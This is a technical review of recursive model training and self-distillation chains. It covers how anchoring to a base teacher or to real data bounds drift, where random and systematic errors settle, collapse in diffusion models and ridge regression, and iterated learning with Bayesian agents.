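Developers who have only text can approximate an arithmetic mixture by combining documents, with 30% from the base teacher and 70% from the latest student. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* also distinguishes this from averaging the two models' predictions for each word. When documents are mixed, the opening of a text is evidence about which model wrote it, so the base teacher's influence on the next word varies. Its effective weight is 81% if it was ten times as likely as the student to write the opening, and 4% if the student was ten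 times as likely.

The theorem applies both to mixing documents and to averaging word by word, but the two methods correct the student in different contexts. With mixed documents, the ln(1/α) cap applies to the whole document, however long it is. With α = 0.3, the cap is 1.2 nats, so a student that learned the mixture exactly would continue the base teacher's kind of text almost perfectly. But the student would get very little correction in contexts that it often writes and the base teacher rarely does. Averaging word by word keeps the anchor weight at 30% in every context, but it requires the base teacher's probabilities on the student's own text, and the cap then applies to each word separately.

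Convergence is useful only if the original teacher is good. Hara and Hino show that when the student imitates the teacher perfectly, the student's remaining error on the true task equals the teacher's error.

### Can a student surpass its anchor?

One objection is that a chain that converges to its teacher can never surpass it. Flouro and Chadwick reply that convergence is the aim, since distillation is supposed to transfer the teacher's knowledge faithfully. This answer is reasonable for someone compressing a model, but less helpful for someone hoping to improve one through repeated training, because mixing in the original teacher removes a student's improvements as readily as its mistakes.

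The cat example shows how this happens. Suppose again that people continue the sentence with "mat" 50% of the time, "sofa" 20% and "roof" 30%. The base teacher is 0.157 nats from these true frequencies and the first student is 0.275 nats away. The anchored chain then improves to 0.132, 0.094 and 0.089, well ahead of the base teacher, before worsening to 0.109 in generation 5 and 0.147 in generation 10. D falls the whole time. The middle generations did better because the first student's errors partly offset the base teacher's. A developer with real data to test on could stop at generation 3, but one who monitored only D would continue and lose the gain.

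Lasting improvement over the base teacher requires information that its predictions do not contain. In the algorithm from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, this information comes from a model of human preferences. Each round forms a geometric mixture of the current model and a fixed reference model, then shifts probability towards the responses that the preference model favours. The idealised version provably converges to a compromise between those preferences and the reference model. Mixing in the reference model still stabilises the loop, but the end point generally differs from that model.

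Another option is to anchor the chain to something better than the original model's normal output. *The Teacher Is Already Inside* (Linghua Zhang, 2026) does this with a looped language model, which passes each token through the same layers several times and can make a prediction after every pass. The predictions improve from the first pass to the last. Zhang extended this trend beyond the last pass and used the result as the student's target, which stayed fixed because it was computed from a frozen copy of the model. The average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 61.15 to 63.69, with no reward and no outside teacher.

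The target had to stay frozen. Zhang also analysed a version that recomputes the target from the latest student in every round, with each student copying it exactly. This is a geometric mixture with a negative anchor weight, −w in Zhang's notation, so the student's log-probability differences from the first-pass prediction grow by a factor of 1 + w per round instead of shrinking. With w = 0.5, the value in the experiments, they would be 58 times as large after ten rounds. The model would eventually put nearly all its probability on whichever word had gained the most between the first pass and the last, even if that word was initially very unlikely.

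*Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) describes a compromise for the same kind of model. It keeps the teacher fixed until the student has caught up, and only then computes a new one. It replaces the teacher because a permanently fixed one eventually holds the student back. Experiments on self-teaching language models also favored a teacher that changes. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), a frozen copy of the base model made training stable but consistently gave worse results than a teacher that slowly followed the student. *When Should the Teacher Move?* (2026) reports a final score of 0.725 on chemistry questions with a teacher frozen from the start and 0.806 with one that moved, although this was a single run.

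### Why not copy the teacher in one step?

If a student can match any target exactly, a developer can set α = 1 and reach the base teacher in a single generation. This is the best choice under the theorem's assumptions, and recursion only delays reaching the teacher. Flouro and Chadwick suggest that successive generations might reduce both bias and variance, and that each student could recover from the limitations of the last. They present this as intuition, not as a result, and it doesn't apply under exact fitting, because a student that copies its target perfectly has no limitations to recover from.

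The theorem is still useful when the loop is unintentional. If a training set already contains text from earlier models, setting α = 1 would mean finding and removing all of it. The theorem shows that, with exact copying, a constant share of the original teacher is enough for the loop to converge.

A developer might also choose intermediate targets because the final one is too hard for the student to learn. *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that a stronger teacher does not always produce a better student, and that a weaker teacher whose predictions are easier to imitate can work better. One remedy is to start with a teacher that is easy to imitate and move on to harder ones.

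Shing, Misaki and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *TAID* that closely resembles the anchored loop. The training target is a geometric mixture of the teacher and the current student. The teacher's weight rises to 1 during a single training run, and it rises faster while the student is learning quickly. They used MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, to compare this method with ordinary distillation, which uses the teacher's full distribution from the start.

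| Teacher and student | Ordinary distillation | Gradual mixture, fixed schedule | Gradual mixture, adaptive schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) to TinyLlama (1.1 billion) | 2.71 | 3.44 | 4.05 |
| Llama-2 (6.7 billion) to TinyLlama (1.1 billion) | 3.99 | 4.18 | 4.27 |
| StableLM Zephyr (2.8 billion) to Pythia (0.4 billion) | 2.74 | 2.88 | 3.05 |

The gradual method did better for all three pairs, even though both methods had the same target teacher. The loss function partly explains the large gain for the first pair, since direct distillation with the reverse KL divergence scored 3.48 there, slightly more than the gradual mixture with a fixed schedule. It does not explain the gains for the other two pairs, where the reverse divergence did worse than ordinary distillation. The students were between a third and a seventh of their teachers' size and could not have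 copied them exactly, so they could not have taken the one-step shortcut.

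## Errors made in every generation: random errors, systematic errors and where they settle

Real students miss their targets in every generation, and Flouro and Chadwick cover this case in a short remark. If the KL divergence from the target to the new student is at most ε, they state that

D(next student) ≤ (1 − α) · D(latest student) + ε.

Applying the inequality repeatedly gives ε(1 + (1 − α) + (1 − α)² + …) = ε/α, so they conclude that the chain ends up within ε/α of the base teacher. With α = 0.1, that is ten times the error of a single generation. They sum the series correctly, but the inequality they apply at each step is false.

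### A counterexample with two answers

Suppose the base teacher gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5, the latest student gives them (0.6, 0.4), and α = 0.1. The target is then (0.59, 0.41). The next student overshoots it and learns (0.64, 0.36).

| Quantity | Nats |
|---|---|
| D of the latest student | 0.020 |
| ε, from the target to the next student | 0.005 |
| Highest D that the inequality allows | 0.024 |
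| Actual D of the next student | 0.041 |

The inequality would follow if KL divergence obeyed the triangle inequality. With p for the base teacher, q for the target and s′ for the next student, the exact relation is

KL(p‖s′) = KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖s′) + Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(qᵢ / s′ᵢ).

The three terms in the example are 0.016, 0.005 and 0.019, and Flouro and Chadwick's remark leaves out the third. That term is positive here because the student's new error is in the same direction as the target's existing error. A student that missed the target by a similar amount in the opposite direction, at (0.54, 0.46), would be only 0.003 nats from the base teacher.

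A D of 0.041 is still below the claimed limit ε/α, which is 0.053. If the next student also misses its target by ε in the same direction, it learns (0.675, 0.325), and D rises to 0.065. If every later student does the same, the chain settles at (0.865, 0.135), which is 0.38 nats from the base teacher, about seven times the claimed limit.

### A bound that does hold

Total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It obeys the triangle inequality, and mixing in the base teacher multiplies it by exactly 1 − α. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, says that TV is at most √(KL/2). Together these give

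TV(next student) ≤ (1 − α) · TV(latest student) + √(ε/2),

where both distances are from the base teacher. The chain therefore ends up within √(ε/2)/α. The bound also holds for averages over inputs, because the average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average.

This limit can be nearly exact. With ε = 0.0001 and α = 0.1, the limit is 0.0707, and a two-answer chain whose errors always go in the same direction settles at 0.0701. The limit therefore cannot be lowered much without knowing more about the errors.

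*Towards Theoretical Understandings of Self-Consuming Generative Models* uses the same argument for models trained on a mixture of real and generated data, where α is the share of real data. Up to constants, the total error after g generations is at most (1 − (1 − α)ᵍ)/α times the error of one generation. This factor approaches g as α approaches zero. In that analysis, one generation's error falls only with the fourth root of the sample size. Without real data, each generation in a chain of length g would therefore need a number of samples proportional to g⁴ to keep the bound from growing.

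Rare outputs can disappear even when the total variation distance (TV) is small. If an output with a probability of 0.001 disappears and the probabilities of the others rise to compensate, TV is only 0.001, but the KL divergence from the base teacher is infinite.

### Four cases for small errors

For small errors we can say more, because KL divergence then behaves like half a squared distance. Let x be the gap between a student and the base teacher, scaled so that D ≈ |x|², and let e be the new copying error on the same scale, so that ε ≈ |e|². Mixing shrinks the old gap and copying adds a new error:

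x′ = (1 − α)x + e.

Squaring both sides gives

D(next student) ≈ (1 − α)² D(latest student) + ε + 2(1 − α) x·e.

The product x·e measures how much the new error e points in the same direction as the existing gap x. If the errors are random, meaning independent across generations and zero on average, the product averages to zero. If they are systematic, meaning the same in each generation, the product is positive from the second error onwards.

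In a chain that starts at the base teacher and has no anchor, the squares of random errors add, so the average D after g generations is gε. Systematic errors add directly, so the gap is g times one generation's error and D is g²ε.

With an anchor, both kinds of error level off. For random errors, the average D stops changing when D = (1 − α)²D + ε, which gives D = ε/(α(2 − α)). For systematic errors, the gap x stops changing when x = (1 − α)x + e, which gives x = e/α and therefore D = ε/α².

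| Errors | Anchor weight | D after 10 generations | D after 50 generations | Long-run D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 10ε | 50ε | Grows as gε |
| Systematic | 0 | 100ε | 2,500ε | Grows as g²ε |
| Random | 0.1 | 4.6ε | 5.3ε | 5.3ε |
| Systematic | 0.1 | 42ε | 99ε | 100ε |

Flouro and Chadwick's limit of 10ε is almost twice the correct limit for random errors but a tenth of the correct limit for systematic errors. After ten generations, an anchored chain with systematic errors is already further from the base teacher than an unanchored chain with random errors of the same size.

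Most training produces both random and systematic errors. Suppose that 5% of ε is systematic and 95% is random. With α = 0.1, each part contributes about 5ε to the long-run D, for a total of 10ε, which equals the claimed limit. In general, the limit holds for small errors only if the systematic share of ε is at most α/2, so the allowed share shrinks as the anchor weakens.

Errors can also fall between random and systematic. If each error has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous one, 0.25 with the one before that, and so on, a chain with α = 0.1 settles near 14ε.

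A developer can estimate how much of the error is systematic and how much is random by training several students on the same target with different samples and random seeds. The error the students share is systematic, and the scatter around it is random.

These formulas apply only near the base teacher. With ε = 0.0001, the two-answer chain with systematic errors settles at D = 0.0099, close to the predicted 0.01. With the larger ε of the counterexample, the chain settles at D = 0.38, while the formula predicts 0.53.

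### Bias in a chain of bell curves

Xu and colleagues analyse a chain in which each generation draws n numbers from a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and the average of those numbers becomes the mean of the next distribution. Here D is exactly half the squared distance between the means of the two distributions being compared, so the unanchored formulas hold at any distance. With n = 100, ε averages 0.005 nats, and after 50 generations D averages 0.25 nats, which is 50 times as much.

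A second version adds 1/√n to every estimate. This only doubles ε, to 0.01, but the average D after 50 generations is 12.75 nats. The added amount always has the same sign, so it accumulates and accounts for nearly all of the drift.

Increasing the sample size every generation can stop the drift in both versions, but the biased chain needs faster growth. If the sample size doubles every generation, the unbiased chain's expected squared error never exceeds twice that of the first model. More generally, Xu and colleagues show that slightly faster than linear growth in the generation number is enough for unbiased estimates. In the biased chain, the sample size has to grow faster than the square of the generation number.

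Random error adds a variance of 1/n per generation, where n is the number of training samples, while bias adds a shift of 1/√n. If n grows like g^1.5, where g is the generation number, the variances have a finite sum but the shifts don't, so the chain drifts without limit even though each generation trains on more data than the last.

Sampling noise causes mostly random errors, while regularisation causes mostly systematic ones. Ridge regression, for example, shrinks the fitted coefficients towards zero every time. More data can also reduce systematic errors, including the bias from ridge regression, but it may not reduce an error caused by a fixed design choice.

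### Errors can cancel

Flouro and Chadwick also claim that, without an anchor, D after g generations is at least its starting value plus gε, so drift is inevitable. A chain with two students refutes this. The base teacher is (0.5, 0.5), the first student is (0.55, 0.45) and the second is (0.5, 0.5) again. Each copying error is 0.005 nats, so D should be at least 0.010 under the claim, but the second student matches the base teacher exactly.

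For small random errors, gε is the average over many chains, and a single chain can fall below it. Xu and colleagues derive, for bell curves, the probability that a later model ends up closer to the truth than the first one, which trained on real data. When every model trains on the same number of samples and the only unknown is a single mean, this probability is 35% for the second model, 19% for the tenth and 6% for the hundredth.

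These odds are of little use to someone training a large model, because the lucky and unlucky errors average out across many independent parameters and the chance that the model as a whole improves falls towards zero. It is therefore reasonable to expect linear drift in a large unanchored model with small random errors, but the lack of an anchor alone does not imply it.

An unanchored chain with systematic errors can also stop drifting if the errors shrink as it moves. If each student in the cat example replaces 10% of its target with equal probabilities for the three words, the error shrinks as the distribution flattens. The chain converges to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and D levels off at 0.20 nats.

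### How quickly diffusion models forget old errors

Researchers can analyze these errors in more detail in diffusion models, which generate most AI images. During training, developers add noise to real images, and a network learns the score, which is the direction in which to change a noisy image to make it more probable. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and follows the score in many small steps.

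Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, study a chain in which a share α of each generation's training data is fresh real data and the rest comes from the latest model. They measure distance with the χ² divergence, which for a student s and real data p is

χ²(s‖p) = Σ (sᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ,

with an integral in place of the sum for images. Mixing multiplies this divergence by exactly (1 − α)², however far the student has drifted, whereas for KL divergence that factor is only an approximation close to the base teacher. In the cat example with α = 0.3, the latest student's divergence of 0.8 becomes 0.392 for the target.

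The main theorem covers the case where each generation adds a new score error. Up to constant factors and an additive constant, the chain's divergence is a weighted sum of all past squared errors, where the squared error from m generations ago has weight (1 − α)^(2m). At α = 0.1, this weight is 81% after one generation and 12% after ten. After one generation, it is 25% at α = 0.5 and 1% at α = 0.9.

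The theorem has several conditions:

- Score errors are small in every generation after some starting point.
- At least a fixed fraction of each squared score error shows up in the finished images, since some errors along the way leave no trace.
- Neither the errors nor the training data concentrate too heavily in rare cases.
- The squared errors have a finite sum over infinitely many generations.

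The last condition rules out a constant error per generation, the case covered in the table of four regimes. For errors that persist, Khelifa and colleagues prove only that the divergence repeatedly reaches or exceeds some positive level. Their analysis also ignores errors from generating in finite steps and from starting with standard noise.

The law's upper bound shows only that the divergence stays bounded, because the bound's additive constant is at least as large as the highest divergence that the proof allows in any generation.

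One step of the proof also reverses an inequality. It bounds a sum of discounted errors by the square root of the sum of their squares, but two errors of 1 add up to 2, which is more than √2. The theorem still holds because its additive constant is so large. A correct version of the step discounts old squared errors by (1 − α)^m and adds a factor of 1/α. For equal errors, this gives a total of ε/α², the limit for systematic errors. The faster discount, (1 − α)^(2m), is correct for independent random errors and gives a total of ε/(α(2 − α)).

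### Tests on a Gaussian mixture and on images

Khelifa and colleagues first tested the theory on a mixture of five bell-shaped clusters in ten dimensions. For each of α = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, they did ten runs of 20 generations, with 100,000 points per generation. At α = 0.1, the clusters gradually dispersed. At α = 0.5, they spread but kept their structure, and at α = 0.9 they stayed stable.

To see how long errors last, the researchers replaced the score in one generation with a more accurate one and measured how much the final divergence improved. Errors from more than ten generations earlier still affected the final divergence at α = 0.1, but only errors from the most recent generation did at α = 0.9.

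This is good evidence that a stronger anchor shortens the chain's memory, but it does not confirm the exact discount, since (1 − α)^m would produce a similar pattern. The researchers also used a kernel density estimator instead of a neural network. It blurs each training point by a fixed 0.6, which is also the standard deviation of each cluster. The same blur recurs in every generation, so much of the error is systematic and does not shrink the way the theorem requires. They fitted the upper curve in their graph of total divergence to the results, so its close match is not a successful prediction.

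The image experiments used neural networks. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, samples quickly lost sharpness and variety at α = 0.1 but kept their quality at α = 0.9. The accompanying chart of how long errors last is weak evidence, because the researchers calculated it by putting measured score errors into the formula they were testing. They also did not know the true score, so they estimated each error from the difference between successive models. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, they estimated that about 25% to 35% of the squared score error left a detectable trace in the finished images.

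### A systematic error that determines the end point

In *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) also work out where such a chain ends up, and isolate a systematic error that remains even if the network learns the score perfectly. The score becomes unstable as the noise approaches zero, so developers normally stop the generation process slightly early, which leaves a little noise in each image. Stopping at time τ has the same effect as multiplying every pixel value by e^(−τ/2) and adding random noise with variance 1 − e^(−τ).

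The next generation trains partly on these images and adds the same kind of noise again. With no other errors, the chain converges to

α Σ (1 − α)ᵏ · (real data smoothed k + 1 times),

where k runs from zero upwards. At α = 0.1, 10% of this mixture has gone through the smoothing once, 9% twice, 8.1% three times, and so on. The average is 1/α, or ten times. At α = 0.9, it is 1.1 times.

A constant share of real data makes the chain converge, but for any α between 0 and 1 and any fixed τ above zero, the limit differs from the real data unless the real data were already standard Gaussian noise. The limit approaches real data smoothed once as α approaches 1, and pure noise as α approaches zero.

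Fine structure suffers most. Khelifa and colleagues split the difference between the data and pure noise into components of increasing degree. The first degree captures the mean, the second captures variances and correlations, and higher degrees capture details such as tails and separate clusters. A component of degree n keeps the fraction

αe^(−nτ/2) / (1 − (1 − α)e^(−nτ/2))

of its original size. With τ = 0.5, the value in one of their synthetic tests, this gives the following results.

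| Component | Smoothed once | Limit at α = 0.9 | Limit at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree | 78% | 76% | 26% |
| Second degree | 61% | 58% | 13% |
| Fourth degree | 37% | 34% | 5% |

When τ is very small, the loss in the limit is about 1/α times the loss from one generation, as x = e/α predicts. For example, with α = 0.1 and τ = 0.001, a second-degree component loses 0.1% in one generation and 1% in the limit.

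Separate clusters disappear gradually. For example, two equal bell curves centred at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, still form two humps after three rounds of smoothing with τ = 0.5, but merge in the fourth. Components that still have two humps make up 99.9% of the limiting mixture at α = 0.9 and 27% at α = 0.1.

Stopping a little later with each generation leaves less noise. Khelifa and colleagues prove that if τ shrinks to zero, at any speed, the chain converges back to the real data, provided there are no other errors. In a two-dimensional simulation over 50 generations, a fixed τ left a permanent gap, while the gap kept closing when τ fell as 1/g or 1/g². But the score can become much steeper and harder to learn as τ shrinks, so in a real system, reducing the smoothing error could increase the learning error. For data without a smooth density, the researchers suggest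 keeping a small positive τ.

The analysis also allows for other errors, measured by the Wasserstein-2 distance, or how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. If each generation adds an error of at most δ, the chain ends up within δ/(1 − κ) of the ideal limit, where κ = √(1 − α) · e^(−τ/2). With τ = 0.001, this is about 19δ at α = 0.1 and 1.5δ at α = 0.9. If the errors shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, they do not change the limit.

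Khelifa and colleagues ran eight generations on CIFAR-10 with this value of τ for each of five anchor weights. They estimated the ideal limit by smoothing samples from a model trained only on real images. They then measured each chain's distance from this estimate using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares image features extracted by a neural network. At α = 0.1, FID fell from about 33 in the first generation to about 5 in the eighth. Chains with larger anchor weights reached a similar level sooner, as the theory predicts.

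A second measurement showed that, by the eighth generation, the chain with α = 0.1 had lost about half the high-frequency energy of the real photographs, which corresponds to their finest detail. With α = 0.9, the loss stayed below 15%. Early stopping cannot explain the loss, because leftover noise would have increased this energy. Khelifa and colleagues attribute it to blurring by the learned model, which built up over the generations. In this experiment, the blurring did more visible damage than the systematic error their formula describes.

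## When the student cannot copy its teacher exactly

Regularisation leads to systematic errors because it biases every student in a chain toward simple functions in the same way. For ridge regression, a standard statistical method, we can calculate exactly where such a chain ends.

### How ridge regression simplifies

Ordinary linear regression chooses the coefficients that make the squared prediction errors as small as possible. Ridge regression also penalises large coefficients, so it minimises

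Σ (label − prediction)² + λ Σ (coefficient)²,

where a larger penalty λ gives smaller coefficients.

The effect is easiest to see if we split the data into components, which are separate patterns of variation in the inputs. In house-price data, floor area and number of rooms mostly rise together, so their joint movement is a strong component. The difference between the two varies less, so it is a weak component. For a component of strength d, ridge regression keeps the fraction d/(d + λ) of what a fit without a penalty would learn. With λ = 1, that is 91% for a component of strength 10 and 50% for one of strength 1.

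Kernel ridge regression extends the method to curves. Broad bends are typically strong components and rapid wiggles are weak ones, so the penalty makes the fitted curve smoother.

### Training only on the last student's predictions

In self-distillation, the teacher and student have the same design. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) studies chains in which each student trains only on its predecessor's predictions for the original inputs. With a fixed λ, every round multiplies each component by d/(d + λ), where d is the component's strength. If λ = 1, then after ten rounds, counting the first fit, a component of strength 10 keeps (10/11)¹⁰, or 39%, of its original size, and one of strength 1 keeps 0.1%. The weak components disappear first, and eventually the model predicts zero everywhere.

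A single fit with a larger penalty has a different effect from repeated self-distillation. Ridge regression keeps at most ten times as large a fraction of the component of strength 10 as of the component of strength 1, however large λ is. After ten rounds of self-distillation, that ratio is about 395.

Mobahi and colleagues fixed an error tolerance instead of λ. Each student is the simplest function whose mean squared error on its targets is within that tolerance. As the targets shrink, the same tolerance allows a larger relative error, so the effective penalty grows. Once the mean square of the targets is no larger than the tolerance, the zero function is acceptable and the chain collapses to it. This happens after finitely many rounds, whereas with a fixed λ the chain only approaches zero.

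The chain provably survives for at least (ρ − 1)/κ rounds, where ρ is the root-mean-square size of the labels divided by the square root of the tolerance, and κ is the strength of the strongest component divided by that of the weakest. With ρ = 10 and κ = 3, the bound guarantees three rounds. Each round also reduces the mean square of the targets by at least the tolerance, so the chain must collapse within ρ² fits, or 100 in this example. Neither bound gives the number of useful rounds, since the predictions can start getting worse long before they reach zero.

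### Adding the original labels

Borup and Andersen (2021), in *Even Your Teacher Needs Guidance*, gave the original labels a weight α in every round. Suppose that the latest student keeps a share b of some component. The next target contains α + (1 − α)b of it, and ridge regression shrinks that, so the next student keeps

b′ = d/(d + λ) · (α + (1 − α)b).

The chain stops changing when b′ = b. Multiplying out gives b(λ + αd) = αd, and therefore

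b = d/(d + λ/α).

An endless chain converges to the solution of a single ridge regression with penalty λ/α instead of λ. With α = 0.1, the penalty is ten times as large.

| Strength of component (λ = 1) | First fit | Ten rounds, no anchor | Limit, α = 0.5 | Limit, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 39% | 83% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 33% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 9% | Almost 0% | 5% | 1% |

The anchor prevents total collapse but still lets the bias grow. At α = 0.1, the loss on the strongest component grows from 9% to 50%. The formula for systematic errors in the previous section would give a tenfold increase, to 91%, because it assumes that the error stays constant, but here the error shrinks along with the component.

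The chain converges quickly because each round multiplies its distance from the limit by (1 − α)d/(d + λ), which is always less than 1 − α. Borup and Andersen found that fewer than ten rounds were usually enough in their examples.

The limit also means that a fully converged chain with a constant α between 0 and 1 cannot beat a single ridge regression with the best penalty. Any advantage must come from stopping early or from changing the weights or penalties between rounds.

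The protection from collapse depends on λ being fixed. Borup and Andersen also analysed the version with a tolerance, where the chain still collapses to zero if the anchor weight α is at most 1/ρ². With ρ = 10, an anchor weight of 1% would not prevent the collapse.

### Tests on image classifiers

Borup and Andersen tested these ideas with ResNet-50, a common image network, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They ran chains of five distillation steps for ten fixed values of the anchor weight α, from 0 to 0.9, and repeated each chain with four random seeds. Each student started from random weights. Accuracy generally fell over successive steps when α was 0.4 or below and generally rose when α was higher, with the best balance between 0.5 and 0.7.

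In another set of chains, the researchers estimated the best weight α at each step. To do this, they trained an extra student that learned only from the last model, then compared its predictions with the first model's on held-out images. The estimates were always near 0.6, and these chains did about as well as those with the best fixed weight. The researchers trained on all 50,000 training images, so they must have estimated α on the same 10,000 test images they used to report accuracy. This gives the estimated weights an advantage, though probably a small one, since only one number was chosen at each step.

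The experiment supports the prediction that a weaker anchor means stronger regularisation. It does not test the λ/α formula, because that would require measuring how much the networks had simplified after the chain settled.

Mobahi and colleagues ran chains without an anchor on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with ten runs for each curve. Test accuracy rose and then declined, while accuracy on the original training labels fell. They also trained fresh networks, stopping each one when its training loss matched that of a distilled network. Test accuracy differed between the two groups, so self-distillation was not equivalent to early stopping.

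Zhang and Sabuncu saw no such decline over ten generations on CIFAR-100. Both results are consistent with the theory, because over-simplification takes longer to appear if each round simplifies the model only slightly. But the theory is exact only for kernel regression, which very wide neural networks approximate, and it does not predict when an ordinary network's performance will peak.

### Why a few rounds can help with noisy labels

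Suppose the true function consists of one component of strength 10 and size 1, and label errors have added a false component of strength 1 and size 0.5. With λ = 1 and no anchor, self-distillation removes the false component faster than the true one.

| Model | True component kept | False component kept | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 91% | 50% | 0.071 |
| One round of self-distillation | 83% | 25% | 0.046 |
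| Two rounds | 75% | 13% | 0.066 |
| Three rounds | 68% | 6% | 0.101 |
| Best single ridge fit (λ ≈ 1.85) | 84% | 35% | 0.055 |

One round of distillation reduces the error by about a third and beats every possible single ridge fit. By the third round, the model is worse than it was at the start. If the labels had contained no errors, even one round would have raised the squared error from 0.008 to 0.030.

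It is hard to know when to stop distilling because agreement with the original training labels falls from the first round, whether the student is losing noise or signal. A developer therefore needs held-out examples with real labels. Random errors in those labels are acceptable because, on average, they add the same amount to every model's squared error.

The method also depends on the noise being in weak components. If the labelling errors form a strong pattern, as when annotators consistently confuse two breeds of dog, self-distillation will preserve the errors and discard weaker patterns that are true.

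### How large the gain can be

In *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, Pareek, Du and Oh (2024) asked how much repeated self-distillation could improve linear regression if the developer chose the best anchor weight for each round. They measured excess risk, the average squared error beyond the unavoidable noise in the labels.

Each component has its own ideal share to keep, which is

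signal / (signal + noise).

An ideal estimator should keep nearly all of a component that is mostly signal and very little of one that is mostly noise. Ridge regression has only one setting, λ, to control the share it keeps of every component. Each additional round of self-distillation adds another setting, the weight α for that round. With r components of different strengths, r rounds provide enough settings to match the ideal share for every component exactly.

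Pareek and colleagues constructed problems in which this reduces excess risk by a factor close to r compared with the best ridge regression. Since r can equal the number of input variables, the possible gain is very large. It requires several conditions:

- The components all have different strengths.
- The true function lies along a single component.
- The developer uses the best penalty and the best weight in every round.
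- The test inputs are the same as the training inputs, with only the noise in the labels differing.

If all the components have equal strength, or if the true function is spread equally over them, no number of rounds beats the best ridge regression. The theorem guarantees an advantage over a single round of self-distillation of only about a factor of r/517, where r is the number of components in the data, so it does not establish any advantage unless r is greater than 517.

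They then tried up to two rounds of self-distillation on three public regression datasets, this time with new test inputs. On Air Quality, the test error was 2.01 for the best ridge regression, 1.99 after one round and 1.06 after two, a reduction of 47%. Two rounds also gave the lowest error on a dataset about aircraft wing noise. Self-distillation did not help on a dataset about household energy use.

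The Air Quality result used unusual weights, α = 1.9 and then α = 17.2 in this report's notation. The final target was therefore 17.2 times the original labels minus 16.2 times the previous student's predictions, which is very different from learning from a teacher. With these weights, a component that one ridge fit would halve ends up 2.7 times as large as in a fit with no penalty. The ideal shares in the theorem never exceed 100%, so the noise reduction it describes probably does not explain the whole improvement.

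Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, explain when such weights arise. If a larger λ would have reduced the teacher's error, the best α is below 1 and the student should learn partly from the teacher. If a larger λ would have increased that error, the penalty has simplified the teacher too much, and the best α is above 1, which subtracts some of the teacher's predictions. In the example with the false component, the best λ is about 1.85. One round of ordinary self-distillation helps at λ = 1, but at λ = 3 it raises the squared error from 0.069 to 0.168.

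Dang and colleagues prove that a student with the best weight has a lower error than its teacher, unless a small change in the penalty λ would make no difference to the teacher's error. If the developer finds the best weight again in each round, the error never rises. They confirmed the pattern for one round on two public datasets and on image features from a trained ResNet-18. The best weight fell between 0 and 1 only for a narrow range of penalties. The image test is still a ridge regression because the network that produced the features stayed fixed.

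Lecoiu, Mukherjee and Sur (2026), in *Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators*, show that far fewer rounds may be enough. They consider data that vary equally in all directions except s special ones, each with its own amount of extra variance. With the best weights and penalties, s rounds give the lowest error among a broad class of methods that shrink components, and fewer rounds give strictly higher error. If there are no special directions, ridge regression is already the best. Their result also covers new test inputs, unlike Pareek and colleagues' theorem.

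The optimal penalty in Lecoiu and colleagues' chains changes from round to round, and they provide a way to estimate the settings from the training data. The guarantee that more rounds do not hurt applies only to chains tuned this way, so it does not cover a chain run with an untuned setting such as α = 0.1.

### Students that are too small

Students with too few parameters also miss their targets, but this error does not build up when each student trains only on the previous student's outputs, as the earlier example of fitting one bell curve to two humps showed. In a linear model without a penalty, the error also does not build up when the original labels are mixed in, because every student drops the same components.

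*Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation* (Xie, Schmidt and Duchi, 2026) proves a related result for one round of distillation from a large model to a small one. The student sees only some of the teacher's input variables. It converges to the same solution whether it trains on the teacher's predictions or the true labels. In the linear case, projecting the labels onto the functions the teacher can represent, and then onto those the student can represent, gives the same result as projecting them directly onto the student's functions.

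The teacher still makes training faster. True labels vary randomly around their average, which makes each training step less accurate. The teacher's predictions remove this variation, so the student needs fewer steps to reach a given accuracy. The benefit is greatest when the labels are noisy. Xie and colleagues report that experiments with clothing images and with GPT-2 trained on web text agree with the theory. They also cite a 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues, which found that with enough data, a student with the best choice of teacher did no better than the same model trained directly.

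These results suggest that limited capacity alone need not cause growing drift. But the proofs are for simple models with convex losses and for a particular matrix problem. Real students are usually regularised as well as small, so the effects of regularisation can still accumulate.

### Chains of learners with a shared prior

Researchers studying the evolution of language reached a similar conclusion before the work on neural networks. In iterated learning, one person learns a language from another's sentences and then produces sentences for the next learner. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analysed chains of learners who follow the rules of probability. Each learner starts with a prior, which is the probability they assign to each language before hearing any sentences. They update these probabilities using the sentences they hear,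 which gives the posterior, and then pick a language at random according to the posterior.

If all learners share the same prior, the probability that a learner speaks a given language converges over many generations to that language's prior probability, whatever language the first speaker spoke.

Suppose speakers of language A use one word for "cat" 90% of the time and another word 10% of the time, and speakers of language B do the reverse. Before hearing anything, every learner considers A 80% likely, and then hears a word for "cat" once. If the first speaker uses B, the chance that the next person learns A is 37%. It rises to 57% in the second generation, 77% in the fifth and 80% in the tenth, where it stays. Hearing more examples would slow the change but not alter the end point.

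The reason is that the prior reproduces itself. If 80% of speakers use A, learners hear each word exactly as often as their prior predicts, so when they choose from the posterior, 80% of them choose A too. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) points out that this is the same as Gibbs sampling, a standard way of drawing random samples from a complicated distribution.

An anchor has much the same effect here as in ridge regression. If each learner hears the original B speaker with probability α and the previous learner otherwise, the long-run share of A is 51% for α = 0.5 and 72% for α = 0.1. The original language keeps some influence, but both shares are higher than the 37% after a single generation.

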